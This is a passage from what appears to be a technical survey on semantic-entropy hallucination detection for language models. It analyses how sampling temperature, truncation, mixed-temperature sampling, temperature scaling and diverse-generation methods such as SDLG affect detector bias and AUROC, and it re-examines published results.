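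Clustering errors can push the estimate in the other direction. If ten answers all mean the same but the classifier separates one of them by mistake, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (Yu and Liu, 2026) studies how such mistakes affect precision. When the meanings are known exactly and their number is fixed, the squared error of the best entropy estimate falls in proportion to 1/N. A weak judge compares answers in pairs and is only slightly more likely to call two answers equivalent when they are than when they are not. With such a judge, the squared error falls more slowly the more meanings can be rare. Halving it takes four times the effective sample size (a quantity that depends on the number of answers and the judge's accuracy) when up to two meanings can be rare, and sixteen times when up to four can be.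 The entailment classifiers in common use are presumably much more accurate than this weak judge, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

### Coarse scores and ties

Five answers can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes, so discrete semantic entropy can take seven values. The table lists these values alongside the corrected entropy and two other scores.

| Cluster sizes | Discrete semantic entropy | With correction | Share of matching pairs | Share of the largest cluster |
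|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 0 | 0.2 |

With so few values, many questions tie, and no threshold can separate them. Suppose an operator runs the detector on questions that each have a leading answer with probability 0.8 and one alternative with probability 0.2. Five answers split 3–2 about 26% of the time, 4–1 about 42% and 5–0 about 33%. The operator can flag about 26% of the questions, 67% or all of them, but nothing in between. If the budget for manual checks covers only 10%, the operator needs some other way to choose among the questions that split 3–2.

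Published AUROC values also depend on how the software handles ties. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) notes that people often leave the term for ties out of the definition because ties are usually rare, but they aren't rare with five answers. In the ranking example at N = 5, AUROC is 0.865 if ties count as half, 0.79 if they count as failures, and 0.93 if the evaluation drops tied pairs.

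Ten answers can form 42 combinations of cluster sizes, some of which have the same entropy. Clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 and clusters of 4, 3 and 3 both have an entropy of exactly the same value, about 1.09 nats, although the largest cluster has a clear majority only in the first. The correction separates them slightly, to 1.24 and 1.19, because the numbers of clusters differ. Weighting clusters by token probabilities allows many more entropy values, but the entropy is still zero if all the answers fall into one cluster and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

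### An unbiased alternative

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of sampled answers that match. With nₖ answers in cluster k, it is

Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Ten answers in clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 have 15 + 1 = 16 matching pairs out of 45, a score of 0.36. A more even split of 4, 3 and 3 has 12 matching pairs, a score of 0.27, so this score distinguishes the two samples even though they have equal entropy.

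Any two sampled answers have the same meaning with probability Σₖ pₖ². The fraction of matching pairs is therefore an unbiased estimate of this probability at every sample size N ≥ 2. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) gives the general result, which also covers triples and larger groups. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest using the pairwise version instead of the share of the most common answer, and show that its true value lies between the square of the top answer's probability and that probability itself.

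Unlike entropy, pairwise agreement is correct on average for the two-meaning question. Two answers match half of the time, so the score is 1 or 0 with equal probability and averages 0.5, the true value. Each individual estimate is still off by 0.5. An unbiased score has no systematic error, but it still has random error, which is often the larger of the two with so few answers.

Squaring the observed shares and adding them up gives 0.42 for clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, instead of 0.36. This calculation is biased toward agreement because it also counts each answer as matching itself.

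### When a biased score still detects well

A more accurate estimate of entropy does not necessarily detect errors better. For example, adding the same constant to every question's score does not change the ranking, so it does not change the AUROC. In the table, entropy, corrected entropy and pairwise disagreement (1 minus the share of matching pairs) all put the seven splits in the same order. All three therefore have the same AUROC on any set of questions with five answers each, although only one of them is unbiased. Only the share of the largest cluster ranks the splits differently, because it gives some of them the same score.

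*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about entropies measured at successive steps of a model's reasoning, with five completions per step. With five completions, the Miller–Madow correction is at most 0.4 nats, and it changes the difference between two steps only if they have different numbers of distinct answers. With ten answers, the correction can occasionally reverse which of two sets has the higher entropy. For example, clusters of 3, 3, 2 and 2 answers have slightly higher entropy than clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 before correction (1.37 against 1.36 nats), but lower entropy after it (1.52 against 1.56).

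Bias is harmful when it varies between questions. It hardly varies between questions A and B, since the answers to each have three possible meanings. With ten answers per question, the average scores are 0.29 for A and 0.97 for B, while the true entropies are 0.39 and 1.08. The gap between the average scores is 0.68, almost the same as the true gap of 0.69.

Two invented questions differ greatly in how many meanings their answers can have. Answers to Question C have two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Answers to Question D have a leading meaning with probability 0.8 and twenty others with probability 0.01 each.

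| | True entropy | Average at N = 5 | Average at N = 10 | Average at N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question C | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Question D | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

D's true entropy is much higher than C's, but D looks more certain than C with five answers and about equally certain with ten. Only the larger sample puts them in the right order. D looks too certain because ten answers to it leave about 18% of the probability unseen on average, while ten answers to C almost always include both meanings.

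Whether this reversal hurts the detector depends on which main answers are wrong. D's main answer is more probable than C's, so if C's is the wrong one, underestimating D's entropy helps the detector. A more accurate entropy estimate therefore doesn't guarantee better detection.

Arora and colleagues found a case outside hallucination detection where uneven bias mattered. They repeated an earlier study of how strongly the grammatical gender of nouns is associated with the adjectives that describe them. The study measured association as a difference between two entropies, so equal biases would have cancelled. Replacing the plug-in estimator with a better one lowered the normalized association from 20.5% to 10.5% for Spanish and from 45.3% to 34.8% for Arabic.

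### Why higher temperatures need more answers

Temperature changes how many meanings are likely to appear in a sample of N answers, but it doesn't change K, because any meaning that is possible at T = 1 is possible at every other temperature above zero. The values below assume that each of question D's answers is a single token, so that the power rule applies.

| T | True entropy | Average score, N = 10 | Average number of meanings seen, N = 10 |
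|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 1.77 | 6.9 |

The average shortfall grows from 0.02 nats at T = 0.5 to 0.48 at T = 1 and 0.91 at T = 2. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) gives the rule that, in the worst case, plug-in entropy becomes reliable only when the number of samples is much larger than the number of possible outcomes. By the first-order formula, keeping the bias within 0.1 nats requires five answers for two meanings, ten for three and a hundred for twenty-one. Raising the temperature while keeping N = 10 can therefore change a question's score from nearly right to heavily dependent on what the sample missed.

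Scores based on agreement with the main answer avoid the entropy bias, but they also need more answers at high temperatures. If the main answer to each of questions A and B is the most probable one, it recurs at T = 0.5 with probability 0.99 for A and 0.46 for B. At T = 2 these probabilities are 0.68 and 0.37. The difference shrinks from 0.53 to 0.31, and the sampling noise grows because A's probability is closer to 0.5. Keeping the difference at the same multiple of its standard error requires about 1.5 times as many answers at T = 1 as at T = 0.5, and about five times as many at T = 2.

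Truncation reduces the number of samples needed by removing rare meanings before sampling. If top-p = 0.8 left only the leading answer to question D, the truncated entropy would be zero and a single sample would measure it exactly, but truncation would hide the model's uncertainty, as described earlier.

Low temperatures create the opposite problem, because alternative answers rarely appear. At T = 0.5 the leading answer to question D has a probability of 0.997, so ten answers all agree about 97% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one alternative requires 14 answers at T = 1 and about 960 at T = 0.5. Extra answers can therefore compensate for a temperature that is somewhat too high, but compensating for one that is too low can quickly require too many answers to be practical.

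## Experiments that vary the temperature

In theory, the best sampling temperature lies between the extremes and depends on the model and the questions. Four groups have tested this by varying the temperature and measuring how well a detector works. Their results are hard to compare, partly because in some designs changing the temperature also changes the answers that count as right or wrong.

### An early optimum at 0.5

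Kuhn and colleagues ran OPT, a family of language models from 2022, on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of questions about a paragraph the model can read. At each temperature they measured how little the sampled answers overlapped in wording, how often answers were correct, and the AUROC of two scores, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy. The latter ignores meaning and averages the log-probability over the tokens of each answer.

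As the temperature rose, the answers became more varied and less accurate. AUROC peaked at T = 0.5 for both scores on both datasets. Kuhn and colleagues explain the peak as a compromise between varied answers, which cover more of the possible meanings, and accurate answers, which help because more accurate models are usually better at estimating their uncertainty. The argument about accuracy is weaker than the one about variety because it relies on a pattern across different models, and lowering the temperature doesn't give a model more knowledge. A more direct reason for the decline at high temperatures is that entropy rises even for answers the model knows, as described in the section on theory.

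Clustering failures also contributed. At T = 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the source paragraph. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of their entailment classifier's decisions by hand at this temperature and found only 61% correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. On CoQA, length-normalised entropy, which needs no clusters, outperformed semantic entropy at high temperatures. The choice of temperature can therefore determine which of two methods looks better. With a better classifier, semantic entropy might also work well at temperatures somewhat above 0.5.

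Kuhn and colleagues give no temperature for the beam search that produced the judged answers. The search included random sampling, so they may have varied its temperature along with that of the sampled answers. If they varied only the temperature of the sampled answers, the AUROC curve shows the effect of that temperature alone. If they varied both, the judged answers got worse as the temperature rose, and some of the new errors were on questions that the model could answer.

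Slips of this kind are hard for semantic entropy to detect. For Question A from the theory section, the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 at T = 1, so a judged answer drawn at that temperature is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 0.6% at T = 0.5. The question's entropy is low whether or not the judged answer is a slip, so the detector would classify these errors as safe. This would reduce AUROC at high temperatures and make the optimal temperature look lower than it is.

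Later experiments don't support the suggestion that T = 0.5 might suit other tasks too. Kuhn and colleagues suggested this because T = 0.5 was best on two datasets of very different difficulty (the largest model got 50.6% of TriviaQA and 82.3% of CoQA right).

### Lower temperature, weaker agreement

Lin and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5 from their usual 1.0 (0.6 for LLaMA 2). They report that, at this lower temperature, scores based only on the text of the answers did worse than semantic entropy with few samples but caught up at about ten samples. This seems at first to contradict the earlier finding that 0.5 is best.

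The measure here is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This is the accuracy on the questions that remain after the most uncertain ones are withheld, averaged over all shares of questions withheld. A random score gives an area equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, and a perfect score gives a maximum that also depends on that accuracy. The table shows the results for LLaMA on TriviaQA with three sampled answers per question. The agreement score is the average similarity between pairs of answers, measured with an entailment classifier.

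| T | Ordinary accuracy | Agreement score | Semantic entropy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 77.5 | 87.0 |
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 92.2 | 95.9 |

The agreement score rises from 79.9 to 87.3, but this does not necessarily mean better detection, because the sampled answers are also the judged answers and their accuracy rose by 13 points. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between ordinary accuracy and the ceiling each score covers. The agreement score's share falls from 72% to 60%, while semantic entropy's rises from 63% to 83%. With OPT, the agreement score's share falls from 70% to 60%. For LLaMA 2, whose temperature changed only from 0.6 to 0.5, both shares stay almost the same.

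Three answers drawn at a low temperature often all agree, so many questions get the same agreement score. Semantic entropy in this experiment also uses token probabilities, which can differ between two questions even when all the answers to both agree. About a third of LLaMA's wrong answers also disappeared at the lower temperature. These were presumably the ones that varied most from draw to draw, which are the easiest to detect with an agreement score.

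The two results are compatible. Kuhn and colleagues found T = 0.5 best for scores that use token probabilities, with ten answers per question, and Lin and colleagues also found such a score strong at that temperature. Scores based on agreement among a handful of answers weakened, as expected with such small samples.

### A sweep with separate judged answers

*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the main problem of the earlier designs by judging a separate answer generated at T = 0.1, whatever the temperature of the sampled answers.

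They tested Falcon-7B-Instruct, Falcon-40B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of questions: TriviaQA and Natural Questions for general knowledge, SVAMP for arithmetic and BioASQ for biology. They used all of SVAMP, which is smaller, and 1,000 questions from each of the other sets. For every question, they sampled five answers at temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0. One language model, Amazon Nova Micro, grouped the answers by meaning, and another, Claude Haiku 3.5, compared the judged answer with the reference.

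The best temperature varied with the model and dataset. With Falcon-40B, semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP. With Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it worked best at 1.0, the highest temperature tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

Cecere and colleagues tested whether a temperature that works well for some models and datasets also works well for others. For each pair of model and dataset, they picked the fixed temperature that performed best on average across pairs that shared neither the model nor the dataset. Its AUROC was on average 5.34% below that of the best temperature for the pair, compared with 5.85% below for a fixed temperature picked at random. Tuning on other models and datasets was therefore hardly better than picking a temperature at random.

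However, the randomly chosen temperature is a weak baseline because its range includes 0.1, where sampled answers seldom differ and which few people would choose for a detector. A comparison with a common default such as 0.5 or 1.0 would better show how much users could gain, but the published tables don't include one.

### Using several temperatures at once

Cecere and colleagues propose to avoid the choice by drawing each sampled answer at a different temperature, a method they call Monte Carlo Temperature:

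1. Choose a lowest and a highest temperature, here 0.1 and 1.0.
2. Place as many evenly spaced values in this range as there will be sampled answers. For five answers these are 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0.
3. Draw a temperature for each answer at random, without using any value twice.
4. Generate the answers and compute the uncertainty score as usual.

Drawing five temperatures without replacement from a set of five values uses each value exactly once. Despite the name, only the order of the temperatures is random, and the order does not affect a score that treats all the answers alike.

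Questions A and B from the theory section show why mixing might help. The model has learned the answer to A (probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 at T = 1) but not to B (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25). The table gives the chance that five sampled answers all agree, which a good setting makes high for A and low for B.

| Sampling temperature | All agree on A | All agree on B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
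| 0.1 | 100% | 30% | 70 |
| 0.325 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 95 |
| 0.55 | 95% | 2.5% | 92 |
| 0.775 | 79% | 1.9% | 77 |
| 1.0 | 59% | 1.6% | 57 |
| One answer at each | 85% | 3.5% | 81 |

The mixture does slightly better than the five fixed temperatures' average of 78 points, and clearly worse than the best of them. Somebody who doesn't know the best temperature can use the mixture to avoid the worst outcomes, but gives up some of the benefit of a good choice. One of the five answers also adds little on many questions, because it is drawn at 0.1, the same temperature as the judged answer, and the two are usually the same.

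The measured results follow a similar pattern. Averaged over all models, datasets and scores, the mixture's AUROC was 3.77% below that of the best fixed temperature, while the two alternatives were 5.34% and 5.85% below it. The mixture beat the temperature chosen on other pairs in 63% of cases. These averages cover 68 cases and five quite different scores, and the pattern changes when the results are split by score. The figures below are average shortfalls in percent, calculated from the published results.

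| Score | Cases | Mixed temperatures | Temperature chosen on other pairs | Random fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 16 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 12 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Number of meaning clusters | 16 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Entropy without clustering | 12 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| P(True) | 12 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

(Llama-3.1 is missing from the scores with 12 cases because Cecere and colleagues used it through an interface that gave no token probabilities.)

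P(True) measures the model's confidence in an answer rather than disagreement among samples. The model sees a list of sampled answers and is asked whether a proposed answer is true, and the probability that it replies "True" is the score. With this score, mixing temperatures did worse than using a random fixed temperature in 10 of the 12 cases. A plausible reason is that the list serves as evidence in the prompt, so the content of the answers can influence the model's reply in ways that it cannot influence a count of clusters.

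Without P(True), the average shortfall of mixing drops to 2.6%, compared with 5.7% for a random fixed temperature. The benefit of mixing is therefore larger for the scores that measure disagreement than in the averages that include P(True). Discrete semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.738 with mixed temperatures, 0.722 with the temperature chosen on other pairs and 0.711 with a random one. The best fixed temperature for each pair averaged 0.756.

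### Does mixing match the best temperature?

Cecere and colleagues report that mixing temperatures reaches "statistical parity" with the best fixed temperature at the 95% confidence level, for all scores, models and datasets. The table lists the AUROC of semantic entropy in every case they tested.

| Model | Dataset | Best fixed T | Mixed | T chosen on other pairs | Random fixed T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
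| Falcon-7B | TriviaQA | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| Falcon-7B | BioASQ | 0.773 | 0.739 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| Falcon-7B | SVAMP | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Falcon-7B | Natural Questions | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.705 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.754 | 0.735 | 0.728 |
| Mistral-7B | BioASQ | 0.728 | 0.690 | 0.702 | 0.691 |
| Mistral-7B | SVAMP | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.740 |
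| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 0.737 | 0.705 | 0.729 | 0.694 |
| Falcon-40B | TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Falcon-40B | BioASQ | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.709 |
| Falcon-40B | SVAMP | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.654 | 0.689 |
| Falcon-40B | Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.721 | 0.710 | 0.713 |

The largest shortfall is for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where mixing had an AUROC of 0.754 and the best fixed temperature 0.824. To check whether chance explains this gap, we can compare it with its standard error. With 1,000 questions, of which between a fifth and a half were answered wrongly, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.020 to 0.028 for the difference between two independent AUROCs. The gap of 0.070 is 2.5 to 3.5 times as large.

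This calculation is somewhat unfair to mixing, because Cecere and colleagues picked the best fixed temperature on the same questions they used to measure it. The highest of several noisy results is usually too high. If five temperatures were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest result would exceed the true value by about 1.2 standard errors, or roughly 0.02. Subtracting this leaves a difference of 0.05, which is close to the threshold for statistical significance. Mixing also fell short by 4% to 9% on all four datasets with Mistral, and by less than 2% on average with each Falcon model. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

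Mistral may work best near the top of the range. If so, the answers drawn at 0.1 and 0.325 would almost always repeat the model's most likely answer, and only the other three of the five would provide much information.

P(True) is a clearer exception. For Falcon-7B on BioASQ, its AUROC was 0.617 at the best fixed temperature and 0.442 with mixed temperatures. The difference of 0.175 is more than five standard errors. The claim of parity may hold for the whole spread of results for each score, but it doesn't hold in every case.

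A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the methods are equal. A single AUROC in this experiment has a margin of error of about ±0.03, so a real loss of 0.02 would usually go undetected. The comparison with a random fixed temperature is better evidence for mixing, because nobody selected the random temperature for its results. With discrete semantic entropy, mixing did better than the random temperature for 13 of the 16 model-dataset pairs.

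Using a temperature borrowed from other models and datasets can make detection much worse. For Falcon-40B on SVAMP, it reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.768 to 0.654. The loss was larger for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.679 at the best temperature, 0.475 at the borrowed one and 0.594 for the mixture. Protection against such losses is a better reason for mixing than the claim of parity.

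### Fitting one temperature

Another approach is to fit a single temperature to the model and task instead of sampling answers at many temperatures. Two 2026 conference papers with nearly the same title and argument propose this: *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Models via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* and *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. Both optimise one temperature and use it for every token and every question.

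Their main concern is calibration, which AUROC does not measure. If eight of ten sampled answers share a meaning, for example, the detector's confidence in that meaning is 0.8. When a detector is calibrated, about 80% of the answers with that confidence are correct. A detector can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5.

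Temperature directly affects this confidence. For question A, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the confidence in the leading answer from 0.90 to 0.994. If the model is right on 90% of questions like A, its confidence is calibrated at T = 1 and far too high at T = 0.5. The second paper reports that the usual fixed temperatures produce systematically miscalibrated confidence and separate right from wrong answers poorly.

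Temperature scaling is an established way to calibrate classifiers. It usually means choosing the T at which the model's probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers. For a two-class classifier, this changes the confidence levels but not the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. For a detector that samples answers, the ranking can change too. Question D from the section on small samples, with its twenty rare meanings, has higher entropy than question C at T = 1, but C has the higher entropy at T = 0.5 (0.62 against 0.03).

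Both papers report better calibration and better discrimination, which AUROC measures. They also report that the single fitted temperature did better than fixed temperatures and more complex ways of recalibrating the token probabilities. The second paper argues that using a single number builds in a suitable assumption about how a model's uncertainty is wrong. Fitting only one number also leaves little room for overfitting, which may help explain why the more complex methods did worse. The abstracts don't give the size of these gains, so it is hard to judge whether they justify the extra effort.

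Most of the effort goes into collecting labels. Someone has to supply questions with reference answers, run the model on them and grade the results, and probably repeat this when the model or the type of question changes. Cecere and colleagues give the same reason for not searching for the best temperature. Mixing temperatures needs no labels, though the user still has to choose the range.

Choosing a temperature by its AUROC also requires a fairly large labelled set. With 200 questions, half answered wrongly, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.033. For discrete semantic entropy, the average difference between the best temperature and a random one was only 0.045, so the choice would often be wrong. Fitting the temperature to a calibration measure probably needs fewer labels, because calibration measures use the size of each confidence value, not just the order.

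If a detector's only fault is that its confidence levels are wrong, labelled questions can be used to correct them without changing the temperature. Lin and colleagues did this with histogram binning, which groups answers with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its group. They used 1,000 labelled questions and 15 groups. For one of their scores, with LLaMA on TriviaQA, the average remaining gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.026. Binning cannot improve how well a weak detector separates right from wrong answers, but a new temperature might.

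The choice between fitting a temperature and mixing several therefore depends mainly on whether labels are available. A team that runs one model on one kind of question, and already grades some of its answers, can fit a temperature. Mixing is easier to justify for a general assistant whose questions vary widely. The abstracts of the 2026 papers mention comparisons with fixed temperatures and other calibration methods but not with mixed temperatures, so they don't show which method works better when labels are plentiful.

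### When noise looks like a temperature effect

A small experiment on mathematical reasoning shows how easy it is to read too much into a temperature sweep. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* tests whether a model's uncertainty falls steadily as it works through a problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one chain of reasoning at T = 0.1 for each of 300 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. After every step, the experiment sampled five completions of the solution and computed the entropy of their final answers. A chain counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

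Monotone chains led to the correct answer more often than the others. This difference in accuracy measures the signal's strength, and the experiment repeated the measurement at four sampling temperatures. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| T | Monotone chains | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, other chains | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
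| 0.3 | 209 | 70.3% | 47.3% | 23.1 | 11 to 35 |
| 0.5 | 212 | 68.9% | 52.3% | 16.6 | 4 to 29 |
| 0.7 | 221 | 68.8% | 46.9% | 21.9 | 9 to 34 |
| 1.0 | 217 | 68.7% | 54.2% | 14.4 | 2 to 27 |

All four intervals overlap widely, so the gaps are weak evidence that any one temperature is better than another. The largest and smallest gaps differ by 8.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is 8.8 points if the runs are independent. The four gaps vary less than one would expect from chance alone if temperature had no effect. Without the intervals, the gaps would suggest that 0.3 is the best temperature and 1.0 the worst, with 0.5 worse than the values on either side of it. The paper comments that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise, which would fit a peak in the middle, but the gaps show no such peak.

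The same paper measures this noise directly with three runs that differed only in the random seed. The gaps ranged from 5.2 to 13.8 points, a difference of 8.6 points, which is almost exactly as much as the result moved when the temperature changed from 0.3 to 1.0. All three gaps were also smaller than those at any of the four temperatures, so the run-to-run variation may be even larger than the intervals suggest.

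The sweep supports the paper's more modest claim that the signal is present at all four temperatures, but it cannot rank them. The rates in the table imply 190, 192, 189 and 194 correct chains, although the sampling temperature should not have affected the main chain. The experiment probably generated new main chains for each run, which adds another source of variation.

If the runs were independent, detecting a true difference of 8.7 points with the usual 80% probability would take about 2,400 problems at each temperature, but the GSM8K test set has only 1,319. Judging the same chains at every temperature would reduce the number needed, because differences in problem difficulty and random variation in the main answer would largely cancel out.

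The same caution applies to the exact peaks in the larger sweeps. Cecere and colleagues used 1,000 questions per dataset, which is too few to reliably tell whether a temperature of 0.5 or 0.6 is better if the two AUROCs differ by 0.01 or 0.02. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a loss of 0.11, like the one for Falcon-40B on SVAMP with a borrowed temperature.

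## Experiments that vary truncation and the search for answers

Temperature is one of the settings that determine which answers a detector receives. Truncation can remove some answers altogether, and several methods replace random sampling with a search for alternative answers. Researchers have tested the search methods much more thoroughly than truncation.

### Few experiments isolate truncation

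Cecere and colleagues list top-k and nucleus sampling among the settings that a robust detector should tolerate, but they vary only the temperature and leave the others to future work. Tests of consistency-based detectors that change only top-p or only min-p, with temperature and N fixed, seem to be very rare. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In theory, min-p = 0.1 would have the same effect as top-p = 0.9 on questions A and B from the theory section, keeping only the leading answer to A but all three answers to B.

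There is slightly more evidence on top-k. *Invoke Interfaces Only When Needed* (2025) varied it on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD and found that detectors were relatively insensitive to it, and that three of them were more sensitive to temperature. One of the three was EigenScore, which *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure how widely ten answers spread in the model's internal representations. *Generation Space Size* (2025) also found that top-k made little difference to EigenScore and cites *INSIDE* for the same result, although its own task was to measure how open-ended a prompt is.

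These results may not carry over to higher temperatures. Chen and colleagues normally sampled at T = 0.5 with top-k = 5, and at that temperature truncation often removes little probability. For example, Question D from the section on small samples has a leading answer with probability 0.8 and twenty others with 0.01 each. Top-k = 5 removes sixteen of those twenty, which together hold 16% of the probability at T = 1 but only 0.25% at T = 0.5.

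### How truncation confounds comparisons between papers

Papers rarely use the same truncation settings, so truncation can cause differences between their results that look like effects of temperature or the detector. The table applies four published combinations of settings to one invented question, whose three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 at T = 1. It assumes the software applies temperature before truncation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests models on clinical questions, and *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) tests them on logical reasoning.

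| Settings used by | T | Top-p | Top-k | Entropy | Chance that ten answers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.6% |
| *Quantifying Consistency* | 0.7 | 0.95 | – | 0.80 | 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.60 | 12% |
| *Mind the Gap* | 0.6 | 0.9 | – | 0.48 | 12% |

The entropy is lower at T = 0.6 with top-p = 0.9 than at T = 0.5 with top-p = 0.99, because only the lower top-p removes the third answer. A reader would expect the opposite from the temperatures alone.

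*Mind the Gap* took its settings from a review of common practice. Repeating the experiments at T = 1 had little effect on how well semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers, although accuracy and calibration fell for DeepSeek-R1-70B. This tested the effect of temperature, not of a different top-p.

### Semantically diverse language generation

Random sampling finds an alternative meaning only by chance. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, propose a method, SDLG, that looks for alternatives directly:

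1. Generate a first answer, which is also the one to be judged. They use beam search with five beams.
2. Give this answer to an entailment model twice, as both of the texts to compare. The model concludes that the two agree. Then calculate how the vector representing each token would have to change for the model to find a contradiction instead. Tokens with a large effect carry much of the meaning.
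3. Score each possible replacement by how closely it matches the required change, and by the probability that the language model gives it at that point. Average these two scores with the score from step 2 and rank all the replacements.
4. Take the highest-ranked replacement. Keep the text before it, insert the new token, and let the language model write the rest.
5. Repeat step 4 with the next replacement until there are N answers.
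6. Weight each answer to correct for the forced token.

Suppose the first answer to a question about the theory of relativity is "Albert Einstein did". Replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, but a model that knows the answer may continue with "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did". A model that is guessing is more likely to keep Schweitzer as the answer.

The weight in step 6 comes from importance sampling, a standard way to estimate averages under one distribution with draws from another. Let p(y|x) be the model's ordinary probability of answer y to question x, and q(y|x) the probability that SDLG produces it. If v is the forced token, the weight is

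p(y|x) / q(y|x) = p(v | x, preceding tokens)

An answer that SDLG produced by substituting a token of probability 0.02 therefore gets a weight of 0.02. Without this correction, an unlikely alternative would count as much as the model's most likely answer. The formula assumes that SDLG would have changed the same position however the first answer had ended, which Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption that needs more study. The method also needs token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a given text, so it can't be used through an interface that only returns finished answers.

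On CoQA, SDLG produced 19% more meaning clusters than ordinary sampling after two answers and 74% more after ten. The table shows AUROC with ten answers per question, averaged over four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Dataset | Ordinary sampling, original formula | Ordinary sampling, corrected formula | Diverse beam search, corrected formula | SDLG, corrected formula |
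|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.452 | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.921 |
| CoQA | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.711 | 0.758 |
| TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.831 |

On all three datasets, correcting the formula mattered more than changing how the answers were generated. The original formula, by Kuhn and colleagues, counts every cluster once, however rare it is, and Aichberger and colleagues also found it in the published code. Their correction weights each cluster by its probability. It rescales these weights to sum to 1 but leaves the probabilities inside the logarithm unscaled, so a question whose answers all fall into one cluster no longer scores zero. The score therefore reflects how probable the answers are as well as how much they disagree.

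The baseline was ordinary sampling at the best of five temperatures between 0.25 and 2. SDLG gained 0.07 over it on TruthfulQA, 0.007 on TriviaQA and nothing on CoQA. The gain on TruthfulQA depends on how answers are graded. In the table, an answer counts as correct if its word overlap with a true reference answer exceeds its overlap with a false one by at least 0.5. When BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, replaced word overlap, the average gain was below 0.01 at the same threshold but about 0.07 at a threshold of 1.0.

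### Beam search as a source of answers

At each step, beam search with width M extends every partial answer by one token and keeps the M most probable results. These are all different strings, so the finished answers are too. Random sampling, by contrast, often produces the same answer more than once. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B. Between 30% and 50% of the answers were duplicates when answers were two to four tokens long, and about 17% when they were eight tokens or longer.

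Fadeeva and colleagues describe duplicate answers as wasted computation. That is fair if token probabilities are available, because one copy of an answer is enough to calculate its probability. A detector with access only to text has to estimate that probability from how often the answer recurs.

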